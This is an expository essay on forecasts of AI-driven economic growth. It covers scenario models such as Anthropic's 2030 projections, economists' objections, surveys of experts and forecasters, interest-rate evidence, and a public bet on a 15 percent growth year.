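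Physical experiments are the obvious candidates for the other half. Developing a cancer drug involves finding the mutation and the structure of the relevant protein, which AI can help with, but also testing compounds in cells, animals and people. More intelligence could reduce the number of failed tests, but it can't make patients respond to a drug sooner.

AI research has fewer physical steps, but it still requires experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas and data to train models, so slow growth in either could hold back software progress. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further progress could depend on recording what people learn at work, in which case even a huge population of virtual researchers would have to wait for the economy to produce more data.

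Time can limit progress even when chips and data are plentiful. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Philip Trammell (2026) finds this implausible, because a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing and some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

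Suppose that each improvement to an AI system requires a month-long experiment, and that researchers can't design the next experiment until they know the result. They get twelve rounds a year, whether there are a thousand researchers or a billion. If each round makes the system 5 percent better, it can improve by at most 80 percent a year, which is rapid, but that rate can't rise until someone finds a way to shorten the experiment.

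Better tools can raise the limit on how much research can usefully be done in parallel. Faster chips shorten experiments, simulators allow several tests at once, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents reduces duplicated work. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology", and the outcome depends on how quickly they improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If they improve just enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

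AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers, since a new copy needs no years of training and can read everything the others have recorded. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still expects automation of research to produce a technological explosion, but argues that we can't predict when from past data on AI progress, because nobody has measured how well very large numbers of researchers can work at once. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The experiment would look for the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

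## Double-digit growth by 2030: Anthropic's scenarios and the economists' objections

The budget economists' AI scenarios stay below 3 percent growth a year, while growth theorists mostly study economies in which machines can do everything. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers cases in between by calculating how the US economy would change by 2030 if AI took over a growing share of office work. In the most extreme scenario, the economy ends up growing by 15 percent a year, half the threshold for explosive growth.

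Anthropic's research institute published the paper. Anthropic sells AI, and its chief executive has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, so it has an interest in the result. But Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, two of the paper's authors, have done much of the academic work on the subject. Korinek and Trammell wrote the review of growth models, and Jones, in his research with Tonetti, stresses how bottlenecks slow growth.

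### From tasks to GDP

The economists divide work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into single instances, such as one particular review. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. The size of the effect depends mainly on three numbers: AI's reach, meaning the share of all work tasks it can affect; adoption, meaning how often people actually use it for those tasks; and the gain each time they do. To a first approximation,

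gain in TFP = labor's share of income × reach × adoption × gain per task.

If labor earns 60 percent of income, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, people use it for 40 percent of those, and the logarithmic gain per task is 0.45, then total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. A logarithmic gain of 0.45 means 57 percent more output per task, or a 36 percent lower cost.

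AI can deliver this gain by assisting a worker or by replacing one. Productivity rises equally in both cases, but when AI replaces the worker, the money that paid the worker for the task goes to the owners of machines. Automation also requires investment in more machines, which raises GDP further. Some automated tasks lead to new tasks for people, which returns part of the income to workers.

If companies could add machines without limit at the usual return, workers would eventually receive all the productivity gains. But over a few years capital is scarce, so its owners earn more. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the cost of renting capital. Displaced office workers also need time to find other kinds of work, and their wages adjust slowly, so unemployment rises.

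### Three scenarios for 2030

| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Extra output per task | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | | 50 | 25 | 0 |
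| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labor's share of income | | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
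| Unemployment | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year, labor would earn 60 percent of income, and unemployment would be 3.8 percent.

The figures for AI's reach in 2026 come from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work. The adoption figures draw on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Together they imply that people do 1.4 percent of all work tasks with AI. By 2030, that share has to triple in the modest scenario, grow almost ninefold in the substantial one, and 21-fold in the extreme one. The extreme scenario also requires AI to more than double output on each task, replace the worker nine times out of ten, and create no new tasks for people. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an explainer for general readers, that would probably take self-improving AI and quick adoption.

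In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Growth is this fast because AI is spreading to more tasks, and it would slow again once AI did nearly all cognitive work, unless the gain per task kept rising or robots took over physical jobs. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

Total labor income in this scenario is almost the same as it would be without AI, because labor gets 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger. The owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Cognitive workers lose pay and jobs, and 18 percent of them are unemployed. Keeping their income at its no-AI level would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, about as much as Social Security and Medicare cost together.

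### Where would the machines come from?

Productivity accounts for less than half of the extra GDP in the extreme scenario. Most of the rest comes from a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. In the model, capital is normally worth 3.5 years of output, so the extra machines, buildings and chips would be worth about two years of output, or around $65 trillion. To build them in three and a half years, investors would have to spend about half of GDP every year, on top of the roughly 20 percent that ordinarily goes to investment.

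That is hard to believe, even with foreign investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their capital supply responds more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify this by noting that automating office work mainly takes computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. Falling chip prices could also lower the cost, but the model has only one kind of capital and doesn't track who saves.

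If capital responds only a third as strongly, GDP is 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent, and the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher. Even with this weaker response, the scenario requires extra capital worth more than a year of output. The extreme scenario is therefore more convincing about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about when it would happen.

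### What the scenarios leave open

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. Like the budget economists, they assume a pace of AI progress and calculate the consequences. Self-improving AI enters the model only through the assumed gain per task, so the model can't show whether AI will improve itself.

AI also speeds up research in the model, but only because a richer economy spends more on research. If GDP is 32 percent higher, the research budget is also 32 percent higher, and the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent. By 2030, the stock is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Better ideas don't make the model's AI more capable, so the model can't produce a singularity. The paper describes its research effects as "likely a lower bound".

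Anthropic reports that some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while others found the modest one too low given what the data already show. More than one thought the draft underestimated how much AI could speed up technical progress.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. For roughly a quarter of the people who answered every question, the model gave growth of about 10 percent a year or more. It calculated these historically high rates from modest-sounding answers to questions about office tasks; the respondents didn't predict such growth themselves.

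### Low estimates from the same formula

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024, using a similar formula. He multiplied the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that companies could profitably automate, the average cost saving, and labor's share of value added:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

That is a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In the same year, Simon Bunel and Philippe Aghion, a coauthor of the 2017 paper on automation and growth, used the formula with higher inputs and got a gain of 6.8 percent: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57. Their gain is about ten times as large because they assume that three times as many tasks are exposed to AI, that about twice the share of those tasks is worth automating, and that the savings are one and a half times as large.

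The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares these inputs with those of Korinek and colleagues. The definitions don't match exactly, but multiplying reach by adoption and converting every gain into a cost saving makes the inputs easier to compare.

| Estimate | Tasks done with AI | Cost saving per task | TFP gain | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% | 10 years |
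| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 26% | 0.7% | 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 36% | 3.1% | 6 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 55% | 13.4% | 6 years |

The modest scenario comes close to Acemoglu's estimate, but sooner. In the extreme scenario, AI does the same share of tasks as in Aghion and Bunel's estimate, but it cuts the cost of each task by more, and the changes happen faster. The economists disagree less about how AI raises productivity than about how widely and how soon people will use it.

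Acemoglu's numbers already look low. If AI is involved in 1.4 percent of tasks in 2026, it has covered almost a third of his ten-year total in about two years. But the formula can't yield double-digit growth with ordinary cost savings. Even if AI did every task in the economy at Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent saving, TFP would rise by only 23 percent over ten years, or about 2 percentage points a year. The formula measures the benefit of making existing work cheaper. It leaves out any new technology that AI invents and the extra capital that drives much of the extreme scenario.

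### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, and that it can lead to an explosion in output in a textbook growth model with plausible-looking inputs. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has bet money against growth of 15 percent. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this isn't a forecast.

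They are therefore skeptics only by the standards of this debate. After 15 years of 4.5 percent growth, the US economy would be 48 percent larger than at the 1.8 percent CBO projects for the early 2030s. Growth of 4.5 percent also exceeds the 3.3 percent CRFB thinks would stop the federal debt from rising relative to GDP, and is fairly close to the 5.4 percent in Anthropic's substantial scenario.

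According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than on things that need human labor or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology growth explodes.

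If each of the five had a 60 percent chance of coming true and they were independent, the chance of all five coming true would be about 8 percent. But they aren't independent, since very capable AI makes several of them more likely at once. Double-digit growth also might not require all five.

The people who predict faster growth mostly haven't published models of it. The figures from Dario Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Sholto Douglas come from a newspaper piece, an essay and a tweet. Imas notes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that Elon Musk went further and predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. The more detailed arguments come from researchers such as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks and slow automation. They conclude that the objections don't decisively rule it out.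 This is a fairly weak conclusion, because an objection can make explosive growth unlikely without ruling it out.

Double-digit growth may not require automating the whole economy. In the extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent with AI doing 30 percent of tasks, none of them physical. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, though explosive growth requires automating 50 to 70 percent. But both models require automation to happen quickly, and the objection to that assumption is strong. A 21-fold increase in AI use within three and a half years would be extraordinary for any technology, even one that spreads easily over the internet.

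In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu replies that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries that were catching up with richer ones. These cases suggest that workers, companies and governments can cope with rapid change. They are weaker evidence about the United States, which has no richer country to copy.

**Spending on what gets automated.** Statisticians calculate real GDP growth as an average of the growth in each product's output, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose half of all spending goes to automated products whose output grows by 20 percent a year. Those products add 10 percentage points to GDP growth. If they become so cheap that they make up only a tenth of spending, the same growth adds 2 points. Trammell (2025) shows that GDP growth can slow this way while the economy's capacity to produce grows rapidly.

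Moll and Imas say the rest of people's spending could go to scarce physical inputs, messy jobs, and "relational" goods, which people value because another person provides them. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) describes a book in which three economists argue that the jobs most likely to survive AI are the messiest rather than the hardest.

The extreme scenario already allows for much of the effect of bottlenecks. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, and scarcity raises wages outside cognitive work by a third. With full employment, the model's equations give a gain in output only about two percentage points smaller if the elasticity is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Bottlenecks become severe when machines do most tasks for almost nothing, and even the extreme scenario is far from that point by 2030. They are therefore a stronger argument against decades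 of double-digit growth than against a few years of it.

Differences in how growth is measured complicate the comparison. The newsletter Import AI describes an estimate by economists that the American "AI economy" is growing by 2,000 percent a year, measured by how much AI systems produce rather than how much customers pay. If people spent half a percent of GDP on AI and official statistics adopted that estimate, measured growth would rise by about one and a half percentage points. Tax revenue wouldn't rise to match, because governments tax what people earn and spend.

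The writer Martin Ford, whom Imas discusses, argues that an economy built on mass consumption must decline if automation eliminates most jobs, because workers are also the customers. The extreme scenario gives his argument some support, since output rises by a third while total labor income hardly changes. Korinek and colleagues leave out the risk that falling demand makes the job losses worse.

The usual answer is that owners of capital can spend the money or invest it in more machines, as they do in models of explosive growth. They will invest only if they expect to sell what the machines produce, so a slump is possible. But governments already fight slumps with public spending, transfers and lower interest rates, so weak demand seems likely to delay growth rather than limit it permanently. The $65 trillion of investment that the extreme scenario needs is the larger difficulty.

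**Cyberattacks.** An attack that destroyed 5 percent of output would lower growth by 5 percentage points that year. It would not reduce growth in later years, and might even raise it as the economy recovered. If the economy would otherwise grow by 15 percent a year, keeping growth below 10 percent permanently would require losses to increase by about 5 percent of output every year. Attacks could do more harm indirectly if companies and regulators responded by keeping AI away from important systems, which would slow automation.

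A few years of double-digit growth doesn't seem to require an explosion in technology. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from the general stock of ideas, although it assumes rapid progress in AI itself. Automated research matters much more for faster or longer-lasting growth, and nobody knows how much it would contribute. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists the possibilities as a singularity, a permanently faster rate of AI progress, a one-time boost, or just enough help to keep the present trend going.

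Moll and Imas also suggest why people in the AI industry expect such fast growth. People in the industry may be generalizing from their own surroundings, where AI is changing everything, or they may want the predictions to be true. This could explain the predictions but doesn't show that they're wrong. Economists who have spent their careers studying an economy that grows by 2 percent a year could make the opposite mistake and expect too little growth.

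Together, the objections make double-digit growth by 2030 look unlikely, mainly because adoption and investment would have to be so fast. They are less persuasive for the late 2030s, when companies will have had another decade to build machines and reorganize work around them.

### What the data show so far

AI has visibly affected investment in the United States, but its effect on productivity is much less visible. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that spending on data centers and their equipment has climbed sharply. Demand has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs, and AI-linked price increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI very little or not at all. The effects on jobs are small and mixed, with some signs of an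 impact on early-career workers.

Economists disagree about how much AI investment has helped GDP. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, argues that American GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI. He notes that investment in information-processing equipment and software rose by 16.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Bivens, in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, accepts that AI spending is strong but rejects the claim that it alone kept the country out of recession.

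Imports may explain part of the disagreement. Planned data center investment has passed $1 trillion, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve paper, but spending on imports offsets some of the boost to the American economy. Imported chips and equipment count towards other countries' output, so AI can account for a large share of investment growth while adding much less to GDP.

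The productivity figures are harder to interpret. American output per hour grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, which expresses doubt that technology explains the faster growth. Carollo and colleagues think that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that the improvement mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

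Imas is more positive, concluding in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that newly revised national figures were starting to show gains from AI, even though Imas doubts that double-digit growth is near. In the baseline model of *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), AI also raises productivity and saves inputs.

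A Goldman Sachs analysis of company earnings reports, covered by Fortune (2026), found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. But in two specific uses, companies reported a median gain of about 30 percent, close to the 35 percent per task in Anthropic's modest scenario. Both findings can be true if people still use AI for only a small part of their work.

The weak national figures are therefore only weak evidence against any of the three scenarios. With AI involved in 1.4 percent of tasks, the formula of Korinek and colleagues gives a total TFP gain of only 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026, too small to detect in national data. Nearly all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. On their curves, people would do 2.6 percent of all tasks with AI by mid-2028 in the modest scenario, 5 percent in the substantial one and 12 percent in the extreme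 one. Surveys of how people work should detect a gap of that size before it shows up clearly in GDP.

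## The probabilities experts give to very fast growth

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, and neither do the teams behind the climate pathways. Economists who estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from one extra ton of carbon dioxide, do need probabilities. A ton emitted today does harm for two or three centuries, and the size of the harm depends on how wealthy people are by then, so these economists average over thousands of possible futures, each with its own probability.

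### Growth to 2100 in estimates of the cost of carbon

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, asked economists for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth in each of six groups of countries, and compared the answers with a statistical analysis of past growth. They put median growth in world GDP per person from 2010 to 2100 at 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, average growth has one chance in ten of exceeding 3.5 percent and one in a hundred of exceeding 4.7 percent. The five climate pathways, which range from 0.9 to 3.0 percent, cover only about the middle two-thirds of this distribution.

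The survey was about growth rates rather than particular technologies. But in an early presentation of the design, Christensen (2015) cites the dispute over how new inventions will affect productivity as one reason the future is hard to infer from past data.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, rely on past data alone. Their model treats each country's income per person as the sum of a common frontier, set by the advanced economies, and the country's own deviation from it. They fitted it to data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and generated 2,000 possible futures up to 2300. In the most extreme of these, income per person falls by more than 1 percent a year or rises by more than 5 percent a year throughout the period. The faster growth would make people about 860,000 times richer. The model has no variable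 for AI, so any fast growth it produces is extrapolated from variation in growth during the twentieth century.

*The Social Cost of Carbon* (2021), by Rennert, Prest and colleagues at the research institute Resources for the Future, combined this model with the judgment of ten growth economists interviewed in 2019 and 2020. The economists first answered eleven test questions to which the interviewers knew the answers, so that those who judged their own uncertainty well could be given more weight. They then estimated five percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th, for income per person in the OECD countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

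Most of the ten experts surveyed by Rennert and colleagues expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. The 1st and 99th percentiles of their combined forecasts for long-run growth are −0.6 and 4.4 percent a year. They named rapid technological progress most often as a cause of high growth, followed by regional cooperation and medical advances. The drivers that Rennert and colleagues list do not include AI.

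The final projections combine the two sources. The weight on the interviews rises linearly from zero in 2030 to 41 percent in 2100 and 100 percent in 2200, where it stays. Median growth in world income per person is only slightly higher than in SSP3, the pathway with the slowest growth.

Rennert and colleagues also removed extreme outcomes at both ends of the distribution. They dropped the most extreme of the 2,000 futures, partly because no country in the historical data has averaged more than 3 percent growth a year for a century. They also left out one of the ten economists, whose answers allowed for the end of civilization. Both choices make sense for writing regulations, since a few extreme futures could otherwise dominate the average. But because the distribution excludes the highest growth rates partly on the grounds that they have never happened, it can't be used as evidence that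 they won't happen in the future.

The percentiles are less restrictive than they look because they apply to averages over many decades. Suppose income per person in rich countries grows by 1.5 percent a year from 2020 to 2100, except in one decade. If it grows by 10 percent a year in that decade, the average over the 80 years is 2.5 percent, well within the range. If it grows by 30 percent a year, the average is 4.7 percent. If the 4.4 percent limit holds for growth to 2100, the economists allowed for a decade of 10 percent growth but gave a decade of explosive growth, at 30 percent, less than one chance in a hundred. They gave income levels at four dates, so their answers don't show whether any of them had such a boom in mind.

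### Forecasts that ask about AI directly

From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the most detailed survey on the subject. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

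Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, and the organizers classed two of the 69 economists as well known. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and region, but the results changed little. People who spend eight hours on such a survey may also think differently about AI from those who decline, and reweighting can't correct for that.

Respondents first judged which of three descriptions would best fit AI at the end of 2030:

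- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

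The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely people use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18 percent. AI specialists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 62 percent, barely more than the economists' 61 percent.

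The groups then forecast US growth, first based on everything they believed and then assuming rapid AI progress. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2045–2049, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI | 80 percent range for 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
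| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Karger and colleagues describe the overall forecasts as close to historical trends, but the typical economist's forecast for the 2040s is above trend in per-person terms. CBO expects almost no population growth by then, so the forecast of 2.5 percent total growth would mean about 2.4 percent per person, compared with a trend of 2 percent since 1870. The two official projections the paper compares for the late 2040s are 1.3 percent from CBO and 1.6 percent from the OECD, so the typical economist in the survey already expects about a percentage point more growth than official modelers do.

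The forecasts for rapid AI progress are harder to understand. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth averages about 8 percent a year over the same five years to the end of 2029, even though AI does no physical work. That is more than twice the economists' 3.3 percent. Adoption explains only part of the gap. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects people to use generative AI for 24 percent of their working hours in 2030, while AI does 30 percent of tasks in the extreme scenario. These measures differ, because AI may only help with the work in an hour of use, whereas it takes over the tasks counted in the scenario. Still, the economists must expect a much smaller gain per task, much less investment, or both.

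Their written explanations support this. The experts pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants, chips and data centers take years to build. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that outweigh everything else. Some of them questioned whether US GDP would still be a useful measure, for example if the economy expanded into space.

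### How much probability is left for double-digit growth

Extreme outcomes are hard to judge from the medians, so Karger and colleagues also combined the individual ranges into one distribution for each group. If AI progress is rapid, the 90th percentile of the economists' distribution for growth in the late 2040s is 8.4 percent. In that scenario, the economists therefore give double-digit growth less than one chance in ten, while the AI specialists give it about one in ten. The economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14 percent, so their chance of both rapid progress and double-digit growth is at most 1.4 percent.

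That number is probably too low overall. It leaves out AI that reaches the same level after 2030, and the economists who consider rapid progress likely may expect it to have a larger effect. Karger and colleagues counted every value above 10 percent as 10 percent, even though some AI specialists gave much higher values, so the distributions don't show how likely explosive growth is.

Other estimates are far higher. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu's judgment that, if AI that can broadly replace human labor is developed, the odds of explosive growth by 2100 are roughly even. They also cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for AI outperforming people at every task was 2047. Together, these figures imply at least a 25 percent chance of explosive growth this century, compared with less than 1 percent for a full decade of it in the interviews by Rennert and colleagues.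 Neither figure is very solid, since the first is the opinion of two researchers who set out to examine the case for explosive growth, and the second comes from people with no particular expertise in economics. But the gap is so large that the choice of whom to ask affects the estimate more than any refinement of method.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has collected growth forecasts from AI insiders and economists, concluded that the two groups mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this among their own economists and found that, for long-run outcomes, more of the disagreement was about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about AI progress. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that people may disagree because they start from different beliefs. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady American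 growth needs much stronger evidence to expect explosive growth than someone who starts from Roodman's twelve thousand years of acceleration.

More recent surveys show no broad shift towards the higher estimates. The forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expect US growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. In October 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80 percent of each group it surveyed expected the world to change little by the end of 2030, as EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports. The question was about the world in general, so the answers can't be turned into a growth rate. Someone could expect both that daily life will look familiar and that the economy will grow by 5 percent a year.

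The same article quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who thinks US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity, a prospect he calls outlandish. GDP would have to rise by roughly 40 percent, as it does in the extreme scenario.

### Interest rates as a test of what investors expect

Investors have money at stake, and their beliefs about growth should affect interest rates. The standard link is the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

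r = ρ + η × g.

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is growth in consumption per person, and ρ measures impatience, the extra return people want for waiting. η describes how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a person who is 10 percent richer values another dollar about 10 percent less. Lenders who expect to be richer when they are repaid will need the money less then, so they demand more interest the faster they expect to get richer.

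With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent gives 16 percent. If η is 2, the same growth rates give 5 and 31 percent.

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to test whether investors expected transformative AI. By the Ramsey rule, long-term real interest rates would rise if investors believed AI would soon make everyone rich. They would also rise if investors feared AI would kill everyone, because there is no point in saving for a future one won't see. These rates were low, so Chow and his coauthors concluded that markets expected neither outcome within the next thirty years.

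Rates have since risen. The ten-year Treasury rate was 5.2 percent when Senate Democrats released CBO's September 2026 letter. If investors expect inflation of 2 to 2.5 percent, the real rate was about 3 percent. The Ramsey rule, with the values above, gives about the same rate for ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. Investors as a group are evidently not confident that growth will explode within ten years.

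It is much harder to tell from interest rates whether investors consider very fast growth fairly likely. Suppose they were certain that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year until the end of 2033 and by 15 percent a year after that. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, the ten-year real rate at the end of 2026 would be about 7 percent and the thirty-year rate about 13 percent. If they instead gave this scenario a 20 percent chance and otherwise expected growth to stay at 2 percent, both rates would be about 3.7 percent, only 0.7 percentage points above normal.

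The effect is so small because a bond's price is an average over possible futures. Explosive growth can make a promise of $100 in thirty years almost worthless today, but a 20 percent chance of such growth lowers the bond's price by at most 20 percent. Over thirty years, that adds less than a percentage point to the yearly return.

A rise of 0.7 points in interest rates would be easy to miss. The 5.2 percent rate was 1.1 points above the average CBO had assumed for the year, and government deficits or heavy borrowing for data centers could explain that gap as well as AI can. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* describes a statistical projection in which long-term interest rates have a two-thirds chance of falling between −1.7 and 3.7 percent. Current rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but very weak evidence against a one-in-five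 chance of it.

The test also depends on who gets rich, because the Ramsey rule concerns the consumption of the people who lend. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labor income hardly changes while owners of capital gain enormously. Workers who expected this would have a strong reason to save more, which would lower interest rates. But they would do better to buy shares than government bonds, and selling bonds to buy shares would push bond rates back up. Rates could rise or fall overall, although a large rise still seems more likely if most investors expected very high returns on capital.

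Another objection is that the few people who expect explosive growth can't move the market. To profit from their belief, they would have to borrow huge sums at today's rates or bet against long-term bonds for years, and their reward would come when they needed it least. A small group could therefore be right without affecting prices. But the large funds that set bond prices could already act on the same public information about AI, so the objection holds only if those funds judge that information poorly.

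### A bet on a 15 percent year

Unlike bond prices, which reflect many things besides AI, a bet can isolate a single question. In August 2026 Benjamin Moll, who expects growth of 4 to 5 percent (see the previous section), agreed to a public bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound after a deep recession wouldn't count.

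The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth. Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. At these four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20 percent (60,000 / 300,000). If everyone is betting to make money, MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher than that and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

The 20 percent is therefore a boundary between the two sides' estimates rather than anyone's estimate. Moll's figure must be far below it, since Moll and Imas doubt that growth will even reach 10 percent. People also make public bets to draw attention to a view or show that they mean it, so they may accept worse odds.

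In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) repeated the economist Arnold Kling's description of the bet, in which Moll risks $80,000 to win $20,000. The odds are the same as before, so Moll seems to have raised his stake. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also joined the fast-growth side, and Robin Hanson has taken the other. Hanson's position fits his earlier work, in which the earliest remaining date for the next jump in growth is 2067.

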